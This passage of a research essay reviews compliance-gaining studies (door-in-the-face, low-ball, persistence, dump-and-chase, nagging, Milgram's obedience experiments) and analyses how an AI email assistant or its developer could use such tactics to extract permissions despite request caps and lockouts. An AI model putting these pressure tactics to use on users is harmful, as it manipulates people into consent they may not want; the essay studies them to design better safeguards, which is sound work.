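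Abrahams and Bell (1994), in *Encouraging Charitable Contributions*, varied the size of the first request within a single experiment. While participants sat in a waiting room, a man secretly working for the researchers asked them to spend either 30 or 10 hours organising a march in support of people with AIDS. When they refused, he asked them to sponsor the march instead, and 66.4% agreed, compared with 25.9% of those who heard only the sponsorship request. The size of the first request made no difference. Dolinski counts this mainly as evidence against the contrast explanation. It also fits poorly with reciprocity, if dropping a request for 30 hours is supposed to create a larger debt than dropping a request for 10.

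O'Keefe and Marianne Figge (1997) proposed that the technique works through guilt instead. Refusing a good cause makes people feel bad, and agreeing to something smaller makes them feel better. If so, the size of the drop between the two requests matters less. Guilt would also explain why the technique works better for charities than for businesses, since few people feel guilty about declining to buy something. And because guilt fades, it would explain why a long delay between the requests removes the effect. Reciprocity explains this less well, because people return favours even years later. Lohyd Terrier and Robert Joule (2008) found that the technique worked less well when the asker said he quite understood if the person could not accept the first request, presumably because this gave people less to feel guilty about.

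Guilt makes people more compliant in general. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (2016) pools 47 results and gives a correlation of .26. This doesn't show whether refusing an outrageous request makes people feel guilty.

A bigger problem for the guilt explanation is that the technique fails when a different person makes the second request. Someone who feels guilty about refusing to help young offenders could relieve that guilt by helping them at anyone's request. A related proposal by Kyle Tusing and James Dillard (2000) has the same problem. They suggested that refusing reminds people of their own standards, including that one should help those who deserve it. Feeley, Anker and Aloe argue that this account, known as social responsibility, best fits the conditions that strengthen or weaken the technique. But if the standard is the person's own, it should not matter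 much who makes the next request.

Mark Pendleton and Daniel Batson (1979) thought that people worry about looking bad to the person they have just refused. This easily accounts for the result with a second asker, who never heard the refusal and so has no reason to think badly of the person who refused. Unusually, it also predicts that a moderate first request should create more concern than an absurd one, because refusing a moderate request looks worse. Pendleton and Batson found evidence for this, but Robert Reeves and colleagues (1991) could not reproduce it.

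Dolinski suspects, perhaps rightly, that several of these processes operate together and that different ones dominate in different situations. Still, the finding that the technique fails when a different person makes the second request is among the better supported, and it favours reciprocity and concern about appearances, the two explanations that involve the relationship between the parties. For either to apply to an AI assistant, the user would have to feel that they owe the assistant something or care what it thinks of them. Contrast requires neither, so it could work on a screen as easily as on a menu that lists a high price first.

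### When a refusal hardens

Magdalena Paska (2002) tried the technique on requests that most people would consider wrong. In a supermarket car park, she asked drivers to sign a petition to abolish the parking spaces reserved for disabled people. Of the drivers who heard only this request, 37.5% signed. She first asked other drivers to help collect signatures. All of them refused, and when she then asked them to sign the petition, only 12.5% did.

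Her second experiment had a similar result. A third of students signed a petition against using public money to support the homeless when signing was the only request. None of the students who had first refused to join a protest on the subject signed.

The reason for the first refusal probably explains the difference. Someone who turns down two years of counselling usually objects to the amount of time, and a single afternoon at the zoo removes most of that objection. A driver who won't collect signatures against disabled parking may object to the aim, which the petition shares. The larger request may also have given people time to notice their objection to a petition they might otherwise have signed without much thought.

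Refusing one request can make people less likely to agree to the next, even when the cause is good. UT Austin News' *Popular 'Door-in-the-Face' Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) describes a study in which Marlone Henderson and Erin Burgoon prompted some people to think about themselves abstractly by asking about their broad goals in life. After declining to organise a blood drive, the more abstract thinkers rated themselves as more selfish than concrete thinkers did. Without a request, the two groups rated themselves about the same. This is the self-perception explanation of foot-in-the-door in reverse, because people conclude from their refusal that they are not generous. It would also explain why people in Snyder and Cunningham's study were less willing to help a second organisation after a large request from the first.

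In three further experiments with 710 people, the abstract thinkers agreed to a small request less often if they had just refused a large one. Concrete thinkers agreed about as often whether or not the large request came first. The technique therefore gave neither group its usual benefit, and using it on everyone would have lowered agreement overall.

If a user refuses to give an assistant full control of a bank account because the request seems excessive, standing permission to make payments may look like a fair compromise. But a user who refuses because they don't trust the assistant with money will object to the smaller request for the same reason, and the first request has just given them cause to think about it.

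## Worse terms after agreement: the low-ball

In the low-ball technique, the asker gets a yes on good terms and then makes the terms worse. *The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) describes the standard example, a car sale in which the customer and salesperson agree on a price and the salesperson then "discovers" that the car costs $500 more. The technique works if more people accept the higher price this way than would have accepted it at the start.

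Isenberg and Brauer (2022) group the low-ball with foot-in-the-door because both use an easy first step to make a more demanding request more likely to succeed. In the low-ball, however, the person has already agreed to the main request, and only its terms change. A car buyer has agreed to buy the car before its price goes up, whereas a householder who answers questions about soap has not agreed to let anyone list the contents of her kitchen.

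### An experiment at seven in the morning

Robert Cialdini, John Cacioppo, Rodney Bassett and John Miller took the low-ball from car salesmen and published the first experiments on it in 1978. They invited university students to take part in a psychology study that began at 7 a.m. The control group learned the time before deciding, while the others learned it only after agreeing and then had to say whether they still wanted to come. Dolinski reports that 56% of the low-ball group agreed, compared with 31% of the control group. On the day, 53% of the low-ball group and 24% of the control group turned up.

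The groups were small, with 34 and 29 students, but 18 of the 19 who agreed after the low-ball came to the laboratory. Door-in-the-face has a weaker effect on what people do than on what they say they will do, but the low-ball's effect showed no such drop in this experiment.

In the second experiment, students in a dormitory agreed to display a charity's posters. The experimenter then looked in his bag, said he had run out and told them they could fetch some from the ground floor within the next hour. Six of ten students complied, compared with two of the ten who knew about the trip downstairs from the beginning, though a sample of twenty is too small to prove much by itself.

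The third experiment took away a benefit instead of adding a drawback. Students could choose between two studies, and 81% chose the duller one because it earned two hours of course credit instead of one. The experimenters then pretended to find a mistake and said that both studies earned one hour. In the end, 61% of the students chose the duller study, compared with 31% of a control group who knew from the start that the credit was equal. When the experimenters had pressed students hard to choose the two-credit study, only 41% stayed with it after the correction. The technique seems to work only when people regard their first yes as their own choice.

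In a variant called the lure, the requester withdraws what people agreed to and asks for something else instead. Robert Joule and colleagues (1989) offered students 30 francs to take part in an interesting experiment on emotions. When the students arrived, the researchers said it was cancelled and offered them an unpaid experiment on memory. Three times as many agreed as in a control group that heard only about the memory experiment.

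### How much the technique adds

Burger and Caputo pooled 19 comparisons from published studies. Among people who got the low-ball, 53.7% agreed to the worse terms, compared with 32.6% of those who heard those terms at the start. (The group sizes they list add up to 20 more people in each condition than their totals, but correcting this barely changes the gap.) They report the effect as phi = .21. Phi is the correlation r for two variables that each have only two values, here low-ball or control and yes or no. This effect is somewhat larger than the averages of .17 for foot-in-the-door and .15 for door-in-the-face.

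They also give an odds ratio of 2.41. The odds of agreeing are the number of people who agree divided by the number who refuse, which is about 1.16 with the low-ball and 0.48 without it. The low-ball therefore makes the odds of agreeing about 2.4 times as high, but it makes people about 1.65 times as likely to agree.

Fifteen of the 19 comparisons favoured the low-ball. The largest difference was in Joule's 1987 study, where 75% of low-balled smokers agreed to go without tobacco for a time, compared with one of 24 in the control group. Without that study, the gap between low-ball and control groups is still about 18 percentage points. A more serious weakness is that Burger and Caputo searched only academic journals, and researchers whose low-balls failed may have had trouble publishing.

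*A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the low-ball compliance-gaining procedure* (2016) covers 23 studies and 4,733 people. Its average correlation is lower, at r = .16, but its odds ratio is almost the same, at 2.47. The two measures can differ because a given odds ratio produces a smaller correlation when few people agree overall. The larger collection may include more requests that most people refuse, or the two analyses may have averaged their studies differently. By the lower correlation, the low-ball is about as strong as the other two techniques.

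The 2016 analysis also found a larger effect when the request demanded more effort and when the asker delayed the target request. In door-in-the-face, delay makes the effect smaller.

Doubtful requests may not weaken the low-ball. Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual (2014) tested it on requests they describe as deviant, and it raised agreement from 38% to 80% in one experiment and from 27.5% to 45% in the other. Door-in-the-face backfired with the petition against disabled parking, but those drivers had just refused a request, while people who get the low-ball have just agreed to one.

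### What holds people to the deal

Cialdini's team concluded that people become committed to the act itself. They drew on the psychologist Charles Kiesler, who argued that someone who freely starts on a course of action feels obliged to continue, even after the circumstances change. Macmillan's *14.3 Effects of Others’ Requests*, part of a psychology textbook, instead explains the effect by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. But Cialdini's team had tested and rejected that explanation, along with self-perception.

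Jerry Burger and Richard Petty (1981) suspected that the commitment was to the person asking. They offered students course credit for taking part in an experiment. When students agreed, either the same researcher or a different one told them there would be no credit and asked again.

| Who made the second request | Agreed with credit | Agreed without credit |
|---|---|---|
| The same researcher | 13 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
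| A different researcher | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Control group, never offered credit | – | 4 of 20 |

The effect disappeared when a different researcher told people about the credit, which shouldn't have mattered if they were committed only to taking part.

Another of their experiments supports this. A man from a multiple sclerosis charity asked students to hang a poster on their doors. He gave some of them a poster, but told others he had run out and would bring one soon. Ten or fifteen minutes later, he or a colleague returned to ask for volunteers that evening. The students agreed more often than a control group only if they were still waiting for a poster and the same man came back. They hadn't agreed to volunteer before he returned, so commitment to volunteering can't explain the result. They may have felt they still owed him a favour.

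Konrad Maj (2002) found that the seller's politeness also affects whether a low-ball works. A bookshop employee offered students study materials for $15, then came back at the end of the class to say that the price was $20. When he apologised sincerely and explained that he had confused two sets of materials, 62.5% bought them. When he merely corrected the price, just under 25% did, compared with about 34% of students who had heard $20 from the start. Dolinski takes this as evidence that people are reluctant to stop dealing with someone who treats them well. The explanation may have mattered as much as the politeness, because a price change looks less like a trick when it comes from an honest mistake.

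People may also worry about how they will look if they back out, a concern known as self-presentation. Burger and Cornelius (2003) tested this by interrupting some people before they could answer the first request. Those people accepted the worse terms significantly less often than people who had said yes aloud. The asker had never heard them agree, so refusing couldn't make them seem insincere or stingy.

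Burger and Caputo point out that the other two explanations also predict this, because people feel more bound by what they have said in front of someone. They suspect that all three processes contribute. That seems right for the interruption experiments, but the results when the researcher changed are fairly strong evidence against commitment to the act as the full explanation.

If the low-ball works mainly because people feel obliged to another person or embarrassed in front of one, it should weaken when software makes the request. At least one study suggests that it doesn't disappear. In *Evaluating Compliance-Without-Pressure Techniques for Increasing Participation in Online Communities*, Masli and Terveen tried foot-in-the-door and the low-ball on people using Cyclopath, an online map that its users edit. Both succeeded, and the low-ball drew more work than foot-in-the-door. But those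 users may have felt some loyalty to the community, and contributing to a shared map is different from granting access to a bank account.

### How far the terms can move

Wang, Brownstein and Katzev (1989) varied the size of the increase but kept the total at $2. They asked a control group to give $2 to the American Cancer Society. They asked the other groups for a smaller sum and, if people agreed, for an additional amount towards a special cancer programme.

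| First sum requested | Additional sum | Increase | Gave $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $0.50 | 33% | 40.5% (15 of 37) |
| $1.00 | $1.00 | 100% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| $0.50 | $1.50 | 300% | 10.8% (4 of 37) |
| $2.00 (control) | – | – | 26.3% (10 of 38) |

A small increase seems to have worked, and larger ones seem to have backfired, but the samples are too small to be sure of either. Chance could easily produce the gap between 40.5% and 26.3%, or between 10.8% and 26.3%. It is much less likely to produce the gap between 40.5% and 10.8%. So the experiment gives better evidence that the size of the increase matters than that any particular increase helps or hurts.

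Its design may also exaggerate the backfiring. A car buyer who rejects the new price gets no car, but someone who turned down the special programme could presumably still give the first 50 cents, which made it easy to stop there.

Burger and Caputo looked for the same pattern in other studies. In five comparisons where the cost rose by at least half, 27.6% of the people who got the low-ball agreed, compared with 35.5% of the control groups. In the two comparisons with smaller increases, the rates were 60.3% and 47.6%. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the study by Wang and colleagues accounts for much of both sets. Still, all four comparisons that failed to favour the low-ball involved large increases for most or all of their participants.

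They offer two possible reasons. A big price increase may provoke reactance, because people suspect a trick when a $5 raffle ticket goes up to $15. Or the first price may be an anchor, a point of comparison that makes $6 seem reasonable and $15 absurd. No experiment had tested either reason directly.

The rule that only small increases work has an exception, however. Burger and Petty removed all of the promised credit, and 11 of 13 students still agreed to take part. Like this one, most low-ball studies involve changes that can't be expressed as a percentage, such as an early start. It is unsafe to assume that people will notice and reject any large change to a permission, especially when the new terms concern how a company uses their data and carry no price. An asker could also split a large change into several small ones, if the effect persists when repeated.

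### Permissions that change after the user grants them

Suppose the user gives the email assistant standing permission to send messages and pay bills of up to $50. The service is free, and its developer promises not to keep copies of the messages. A few days later, the assistant says it can work only if the developer keeps copies, and asks whether to continue. This ordinary low-ball takes two requests, which fit within the weekly limit of three, and the lockout never starts because the user hasn't refused anything.

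A waiting period would force a gap between the user's agreement and the worse terms. That could make the low-ball more effective, because *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the low-ball compliance-gaining procedure* found a stronger effect when the asker deferred the target request. The user might also have reorganised their work around the agreement by the time the assistant asked again. On the other hand, a gap gives the user time to think, and the experiments with students are weak evidence about delays of several weeks.

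The developer could instead change the terms without asking. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission brought such a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. According to the Commission, Gateway had promised customers not to rent their personal information to other companies without their explicit consent. It began renting the information anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this and applied the new policy to information it had already collected. Gateway settled the case.

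This case involved a privacy policy rather than a permission prompt, but the same thing could happen to the assistant's user. The customers' original consent didn't cover the new use, and they had no chance to accept or reject the worse terms. It therefore isn't really a low-ball, and the psychology of commitment has little to do with it.

Read literally, a cap on requests would not count a change to the terms after the user has agreed, or a notice that treats continued use of the service as acceptance. A strict cap could even encourage such notices, since a developer allowed only three requests a week has a reason to save them and put new terms in a notice. A better cap would count a change as a new request whenever it widens what the assistant may do, raises the price or adds a use of the user's data. Changes that only narrow the permission need not count.

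Intent is a poor substitute for that test. The experimenters planned their "mistakes", but the students couldn't tell, and a user can't tell whether a developer always meant to keep the messages or only later found a need to. Either way, the user feels much the same pressure to accept the new terms.

Counting the change as a request would give the user a chance to refuse it, but whether the earlier permission still holds depends on a separate rule about when new terms void it. If the old terms continue after a refusal, the user loses nothing by refusing, much like the donor who stops at 50 cents. If the assistant stops working, the user must weigh the new terms against losing a service they already rely on.

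## The same request again: persistence and nagging

The simplest response to a refusal is to ask again. Two experiments on persistence seem to contradict each other. In one, almost nobody who refused a request agreed to a similar one moments later. In the other, more than four in ten people agreed to a second request after refusing the first.

Cialdini's team ran the first in 1975, to test whether door-in-the-face works simply because the asker asks twice. They asked 24 people to take young offenders to a museum for two hours and then, whatever the answer, to take them to the zoo for two hours. Eight agreed to the museum, and seven of those also agreed to the zoo. Of the 16 who refused the museum, only one agreed to the zoo. Overall, a third agreed to the zoo, the same as in the control group.

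Newark, Flynn and Bohns (2014), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, got a very different result at Stanford University. They had 19 students each ask 15 strangers to fill in a one-page questionnaire and then, whatever the answer, to post a letter. On average, 33% agreed to the questionnaire. Of those who refused it, 43% agreed to post the letter, although the students had predicted 18%.

Sixteen refusers is a small group, but chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If each had a 43% chance of agreeing to the zoo trip, at most one would agree in only about 1 of every 600 repetitions of the experiment.

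### A similar request and a different one

The museum and zoo trips involved the same young people, amount of time and day of the week. Someone who was busy on Saturday, or nervous about looking after young offenders, had the same reason to refuse both.

The questionnaire and the letter were similar in size but had little else in common. Newark and colleagues had asked 82 adults to rate 12 favours from 1 (very small) to 7 (extremely large), and these two averaged 3.00 and 3.16. But unlike the raters, the strangers were walking across the Stanford campus, and the post office was at most 50 yards out of their way. A person in a hurry can take a letter more easily than stop to answer questions. The students also pointed out that the stranger was already heading towards the post office, whereas they gave no reason for the questionnaire.

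Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Researchers* (2013), an article about the work, claims that refusing once made people more likely to agree the second time. The experiment can't show that, because nobody was asked only to post the letter. If 60% of passers-by would have posted it without an earlier request, 43% among people who had just refused a favour would be unremarkable. The experiment gives better evidence about the askers, who read far too much into a refusal.

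In 2011 Dolinski published an experiment that avoids this problem by reversing the order of the requests for half the participants. An experimenter visited 400 students in their dormitories, saying that he was helping a blind friend. He asked each student either to complete a 30-minute survey or to read five pages of a textbook into a recorder, and later asked for the other favour. Overall, 48.8% agreed to the first request. Of the 102 students who refused it and heard the second request straight away, 58% agreed to the second, compared with 39% of the 103 who refused the first and heard the second two or three days later. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

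The 58% is more impressive than it looks, because everyone in that group had just said no and was probably less obliging than students in general. Refusing one favour can apparently make people readier to grant another, at least for a short time and for a sympathetic cause. This doesn't extend to a near copy of the request they refused.

That is a problem for the email assistant's lockout, which applies only to the request the user refused. If the user declines to let the assistant make payments, it can immediately ask for access to the calendar. The lockout therefore blocks the immediate repeat, which hardly worked in 1975, but still allows the sequence that worked in the dormitories.

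### The discomfort of refusing twice

Newark and colleagues think people agree to the second favour because it is unpleasant to refuse the same person again. In one of their questionnaires, 101 adults recalled a favour they had asked for or been asked for, then imagined a different favour of similar size between the same two people. Those who had refused the earlier favour rated how uncomfortable they would feel refusing again at 4.21 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had asked for the earlier favour guessed how uncomfortable the other person would feel, and their average was 2.72.

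The askers seem to have attributed the refusal to the other person's character. In another study with 116 adults, people who imagined being turned down rated the other person's helpfulness at 4.1 out of 7. People who imagined refusing rated their own at 5.77, so they didn't think one refusal made them unhelpful.

It is less clear that a second refusal is harder than a first. In the study of remembered favours, people who had refused once expected less discomfort from refusing now than people who had agreed once (4.21 against 4.89). The order reversed in the further study, which involved larger favours, first putting someone up for a weekend and then helping them move house (4.82 for those who had refused, 3.86 for those who had agreed). Neither study measured how uncomfortable people find it to refuse a first request. The safest reading is that refusing is still uncomfortable the second time,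 and that the askers did not expect this.

Newark and colleagues also suggest a limit that would reconcile their result with the one from 1975. Someone who keeps asking for virtually the same thing may seem rude, and rude people are easier to refuse. In *To comply or not comply*, people who had refused one organisation were, if anything, less willing than the control group to help another. The explanation fits this result too, because they hadn't yet refused the second organisation anything and so had no reason to feel bad about turning it down.

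### Asking why not

A more determined asker can argue with a refusal by asking "why not?" and trying to answer whatever objection comes back. The aim is to turn a flat refusal into an obstacle that the asker can remove. Franklin Boster and colleagues (2009) called this technique dump-and-chase, and Dean's *Don't Take No For An Answer* summarises the results.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked 60 passers-by to watch a bicycle for ten minutes. In the second, they asked 67 people to give some time to a theatre group that taught students about sexuality.

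| Technique | Watched the bicycle | Helped the theatre group |
|---|---|---|
| Dump-and-chase | 60% | 50% |
| Request with a superficial reason | 45% | 13% |
| Door-in-the-face | 20% | 36% |
| Foot-in-the-door | Not tested | 26% |

With fewer than about 20 people per group, the ranking isn't reliable. The door-in-the-face rate for the bicycle is also odd, since it is half the rate for the plain request. The asker first wanted 20 minutes and then said ten would be enough, so passers-by may reasonably have doubted that he would be back in ten.

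Neither experiment had a separate control group, but in the bicycle experiment the dump-and-chase group's first answers are a useful substitute. Of that group, 40% agreed before the asker argued. Arguing raised this to 60%, which means it persuaded a third of the people who had just refused, or about four people if the groups were equal in size. The rise isn't statistically significant if one treats the figures as coming from two separate groups, but they came from the same people.

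Other techniques, such as foot-in-the-door, can get fewer people to agree than a plain request would. With persistence, the asker makes the plain request first and repeats it only to people who refuse, so the total can't fall below the number who agreed at first unless some of them withdraw.

Boster's team suggested that persistence makes the request seem urgent, which could arouse guilt or sympathy. Dean prefers an explanation based on cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable if they keep refusing after losing their reason to refuse. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Dissonance would matter more for software, since it doesn't require the user to feel sorry for anyone.

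A cap that counts only requests for permission could miss dump-and-chase, because "Why not?" is a request for a reason and a rebuttal isn't a request at all. To stop the technique, the email assistant's lockout would have to cover any further attempt to discuss the refused permission, unless the user brings it up.

### Asking again much later

Survey organisations routinely go back to people who have refused an interview, which they call refusal conversion. In many surveys, people who first refused make up a significant minority of the completed interviews. Someone who refused because they were ill or busy may be happy to talk a couple of months later.

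FORS (2019), a guide from a Swiss social-science centre, explains that fieldwork agencies distinguish "soft" refusals from "hard" ones. They usually call back people who are unavailable now but haven't ruled out taking part later (soft refusals), but usually not people who never want to hear about the study again (hard refusals). Any conversion rate therefore describes people whom the agency already thought worth another try, and doesn't show that a typical refusal is open to revision. The line between the two groups isn't always clear, and the decision is partly a matter of judgement.

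Cost also limits the practice. *The long-term effectiveness of refusal conversion procedures on longitudinal surveys* (2006), which uses British data from 1994 to 2003, calls conversion attempts expensive and in need of justification. A survey that interviews the same people every year also gains little from someone who gives in once and then drops out. Neither limit applies to software, because prompts cost little to repeat and a permission stays in effect after the user grants it.

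The best data on asking people again about a permission come from organ donation. In *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, Kessler and Roth (2025) gave 1,043 Massachusetts residents the chance to change their real donor status. Of the 377 who were not registered, 27.1% signed up, and fewer than 1% of the registered donors left, for a net gain of 96 donors. Everyone in the laboratory part of the study had faced the question before, according to a radio interview published by the New Orleans public station WWNO (2015).

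Kessler and Roth had no comparison group that they didn't ask, but few people would have happened to register during the same half hour without being asked. The effect of asking again is harder to separate from the effect of asking in a quiet place instead of a motor-vehicle office. Some participants also saw a list of the organs they could donate. The wording of the choice seems to have mattered little, since making people answer yes or no produced no more registrations than letting them tick a box or leave it blank.

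Many of these people had probably never objected to donation. In a national survey that Kessler and Roth cite, about 90% supported organ donation, but only half had registered. For someone who supports donation but hasn't registered, the later yes may express what they want better than the earlier no. The question also let registered donors remove themselves just as easily. By contrast, an app that asks for permission again after a refusal usually stops asking once the user agrees, and doesn't later check whether they still do.

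### What five requests add up to

How much an asker gains by repeating a request depends on why people refused the first time. Suppose that 20% of people agree when asked once. If everyone has the same 20% chance each time, and earlier answers make no difference, the share who have agreed after n requests is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 67% after five requests. At the other extreme, 20% of people always agree and the rest never do, so the share is still 20% after five requests, and the last four only annoy people.

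The truth probably lies between these, with some people nearly certain to refuse and others undecided. A Beta distribution conveniently describes such a spread of chances between 0 and 1. Two numbers, a and b, set its shape, and the average chance is a/(a + b). With a = 0.5 and b = 2, the average is again 20%, but most people fall below it and a few are far above.

To find the share still refusing after five requests, multiply the average chances of refusal at each step:

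2/2.5 × 3/3.5 × 4/4.5 × 5/5.5 × 6/6.5 = 0.51

So about 49% have agreed by then.

| Requests made | Everyone has a 20% chance each time | Chances vary between people | 20% always agree, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 31% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 49% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 61% | 20% |

In the middle case, each person's chance of agreeing stays the same from one request to the next. The people who are easiest to persuade agree early, so the share of the remaining people who agree falls from 20% on the first request to 14% on the second and 8% on the fifth.

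We can therefore tell the three cases apart by comparing how often people agree to the first request with how often those who refused it agree to the second. The second rate should equal the first if everyone has the same chance of agreeing, be zero if people never change their minds, and fall in between if chances vary.

| Experiment | Second request | Agreed to the first | Agreed to the second after refusing the first |
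|---|---|---|---|
| Cialdini's team | Nearly the same, at once | 33% | 6% |
| Kessler and Roth | The same, after a longer gap | 46% | 27% |
| Boster's team (bicycle) | The same, after "why not?" | 40% | About 33% |
| Newark and colleagues | Different, at once | 33% | 43% |
| Dolinski | Different, at once | 49% | 58% |
| Dolinski | Different, two or three days later | 49% | 39% |

The immediate repeat in 1975 comes close to the case in which people never change their minds. The organ donors only roughly fit the middle case, because the 46% is the share of laboratory participants who were already registered, and some of them may have needed more than one request. Dump-and-chase comes close to the case in which each request has an equal chance, but the asker had added arguments. In two rows the second rate is higher than the first, which none of the three cases allows. In both, the second request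 was for something else.

The time between requests may matter as much as their number. A person asked the same thing twice within a minute is in the same mood and has the same objection. After a few months, the person's circumstances may have changed, and the second answer depends less on the first. Spacing requests out could therefore make each one more likely to succeed, though the asker can make fewer of them.

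The email assistant's 14-day lockout would allow it to make the same request 27 times in a year. If each request has an independent 20% chance of success, more than 99% of users will agree within the year. In the middle case about three quarters will, and in the last case still only 20%. None of the experiments followed people through even five requests, so these figures are not forecasts and only illustrate how much the result depends on the assumption.

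Real people may also respond differently as the requests pile up. Reactance and the habit of dismissing prompts unread would both lower the chance of agreement with each request. If that chance started at 20% and halved each time, the chance of at least one agreement in five requests would be 34%. Fatigue with refusing would raise the chance with each request. If it started at 20% and rose by five percentage points each time, the chance of at least one agreement in five requests would be 84%.

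Even strong reactance would be hard to see in the number of permissions granted, because a failed request doesn't lower that number. It falls only if people withdraw permission or stop using the product. A developer who looks only at that number will nearly always conclude that asking again was worthwhile.

### Nagging as a charge for refusing

Nagging makes fatigue more likely because the software interrupts something the user is trying to do. In *Keeping Consumers in the Dark* (2021), Hung classes nagging as a dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make. European privacy regulators call a similar practice "continuous prompting". Hung's examples include Google Maps, which asked users who had turned off location services, each time they opened the app, to turn them on again, and Uber's app, which encouraged drivers to keep working when they tried to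 finish for the day.

*Nagging*, an entry in the Deceptive Patterns online catalogue, compares the practice to a tax on users who don't comply. Each interruption takes a little time and attention, and eventually it becomes easier to give in. In 2018, Instagram repeatedly asked users for months to turn on notifications, and they could decline only by pressing "Not Now".

Someone who opens a map app four times a day and takes three seconds to dismiss the prompt each time spends about 73 minutes a year refusing. A 14-day lockout after each refusal would cut that to less than a minute and a half, whether or not it changed the chance that the user eventually agrees.

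When a user decides whether to give in, future prompts matter more than those already dismissed, because agreeing can't recover lost time. A user who expects the question every day for years has a reason to agree the first time it appears. A "Not Now" button encourages that expectation, while a button that ends the requests for good removes it. A cap may therefore protect users less if they don't know about it than if the prompt states it.

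There is much less evidence on how well nagging works than on how common it is. When Hung wrote, no in-depth study had measured its effect separately. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz had compared mild and aggressive sets of dark patterns with a neutral design, and found that the patterns had a substantial effect in combination. But they had mixed nagging with confusing questions and obstacles to refusal, so their experiment doesn't show how much the nagging contributed. Hung also cites research by Colin Gray and colleagues suggesting that users tend not to recognise nagging until some time has passed, as one would expect, since the first prompt is only a question.

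Hung identifies two direct harms. One is the loss of attention, which she calls "attentional theft", a term from the legal scholar Tim Wu. Wu gives the example of phone calls on aircraft. Passengers and crew objected to allowing them because of the stress and disruption, even as worries about interference with the plane's communications faded.

Nagging also harms consent, though Hung's argument that it makes consent meaningless seems too strong. She accepts that people who give in probably understood what they were agreeing to and were not tricked, and some will have changed their minds for good reasons. The organ donor example suggests a way to tell when this has happened. The donors had no reason to think the researchers would keep asking until they registered, so they are unlikely to have registered just to be left alone. When an app will keep asking until the user agrees, some people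 agree just to make it stop, and their agreement is poor evidence that they want what it allows.

Hung does not count reminders to update antivirus software as nagging, because they serve the user's interests, but admits that one person's nag may be another's helpful reminder. A frequency cap avoids the question of whose interests a prompt serves, but it would also block some useful warnings.

An email assistant could also nag other people in its user's name. In 2015 LinkedIn agreed to pay $13 million to settle a lawsuit over invitations it had emailed to its users' contacts. The users had agreed to one invitation per contact, but LinkedIn followed each one with up to two reminders. A limit on how often an assistant may ask its own user does not protect the people who receive its emails.

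The routine questions that standing permission would end don't count towards the assistant's weekly limit. If the assistant asks the user to approve 40 drafts a day and each approval takes three seconds, the user spends about 12 hours a year on approvals that one click would end. The pressure to grant standing permission can therefore grow even if the assistant asks for it only once. The developer needn't have planned this, since an assistant that is merely cautious would take up just as much of the user's time.

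## Many small steps

Most experiments so far have involved only two requests. The sceptic's case against caps depends on a longer series, in which each request goes slightly beyond the last. In the best-known example, the asker worked under a cap and still got what he wanted from most people.

### Thirty switches and four prods

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men from the New Haven area for what they believed was a study of memory. Each man tested a "learner" in the next room, who was secretly working for Milgram, and punished wrong answers with what he believed were electric shocks. The machine had 30 switches, rising from 15 volts to 450 in steps of 15. The man had to move up one switch after every wrong answer, and the learner got about three in four answers wrong. The man also had to announce each voltage before giving the shock, which made it hard to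 lose track of how far he had gone.

If a man balked, the experimenter used up to four scripted prods in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the man still refused after the fourth, the session ended. An equivalent rule for permission prompts would let an AI ask four more times after a refusal and then never again.

Twenty-six of the 40 men continued to 450 volts. Milgram had described the procedure to 14 psychology students at Yale, and even the most pessimistic expected only 3 people in 100 to reach that level.

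The cap on prods had two gaps. First, the experimenter started again from the first prod each time a man balked, so a man who gave way at the fourth prod before every shock would have heard 120 prods without ending the session. Second, the cap didn't cover the increases in voltage. The experimenter told each man at the beginning to move up one switch after each error, and this instruction didn't count as a prod, so a man who never objected could reach 450 volts without hearing one.

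In this version the learner made no sound until the 300-volt shock, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then went silent. All the refusals came after the pounding began.

| Shock | Men who gave it | Refused to give the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 285 volts | 40 | 0 |
| 300 volts | 40 | 5 |
| 315 volts | 35 | 4 |
| 330 volts | 31 | 2 |
| 345 volts | 29 | 1 |
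| 360 volts | 28 | 1 |
| 375 volts | 27 | 1 |
| 390 to 435 volts | 26 | 0 |

After 300 volts, the men became less likely to refuse as the shocks got stronger. About one in eight refused when the learner first pounded, and nobody who gave the 390-volt shock stopped before the end. This is probably partly because the people readiest to refuse left early, as they do with repeated requests. The learner's silence after 315 volts may also have mattered, because nothing new happened that might have prompted a man to stop.

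### Going beyond the script

Milgram recorded most of the sessions, and the tapes show that the experimenter did not always keep to his four prods. *Rhetoric and resistance* (Gibson, 2015) describes a later version of the experiment in which the learner protested aloud. In three sessions, the experimenter responded to a refusal by leaving the room, apparently to check on the learner. In one of these, the participant had said he would not go on unless the learner agreed. The experimenter came back after about 50 seconds and told him the learner was willing, and the participant gave two more shocks. When the learner demanded to be let out at 150 volts, the participant refused again. He kept refusing through the last prod, although the experimenter twice mentioned his visit to the other room.

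Milgram's published accounts don't mention this tactic. *Developing psychology's archival sensibilities* (Gibson, 2017) recounts that the psychologist John Darley had already noticed in 1995, from transcripts Milgram himself published, that the experimenter argued with participants instead of only reading out prods. A limit on prods can therefore miss reassurance and argument, just as a cap on requests can miss dump-and-chase.

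The scripted prods, at least the later ones, were not very effective either. Gibson reports that participants typically stopped after hearing the fourth. Jerry Burger, who studied the low-ball, used the same four prods in a partial repeat of the experiment. Jarrett (2011) reports in *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies* that everyone who heard the last prod refused to continue. Burger's team concluded that the more a prod resembled an order, the less it worked.

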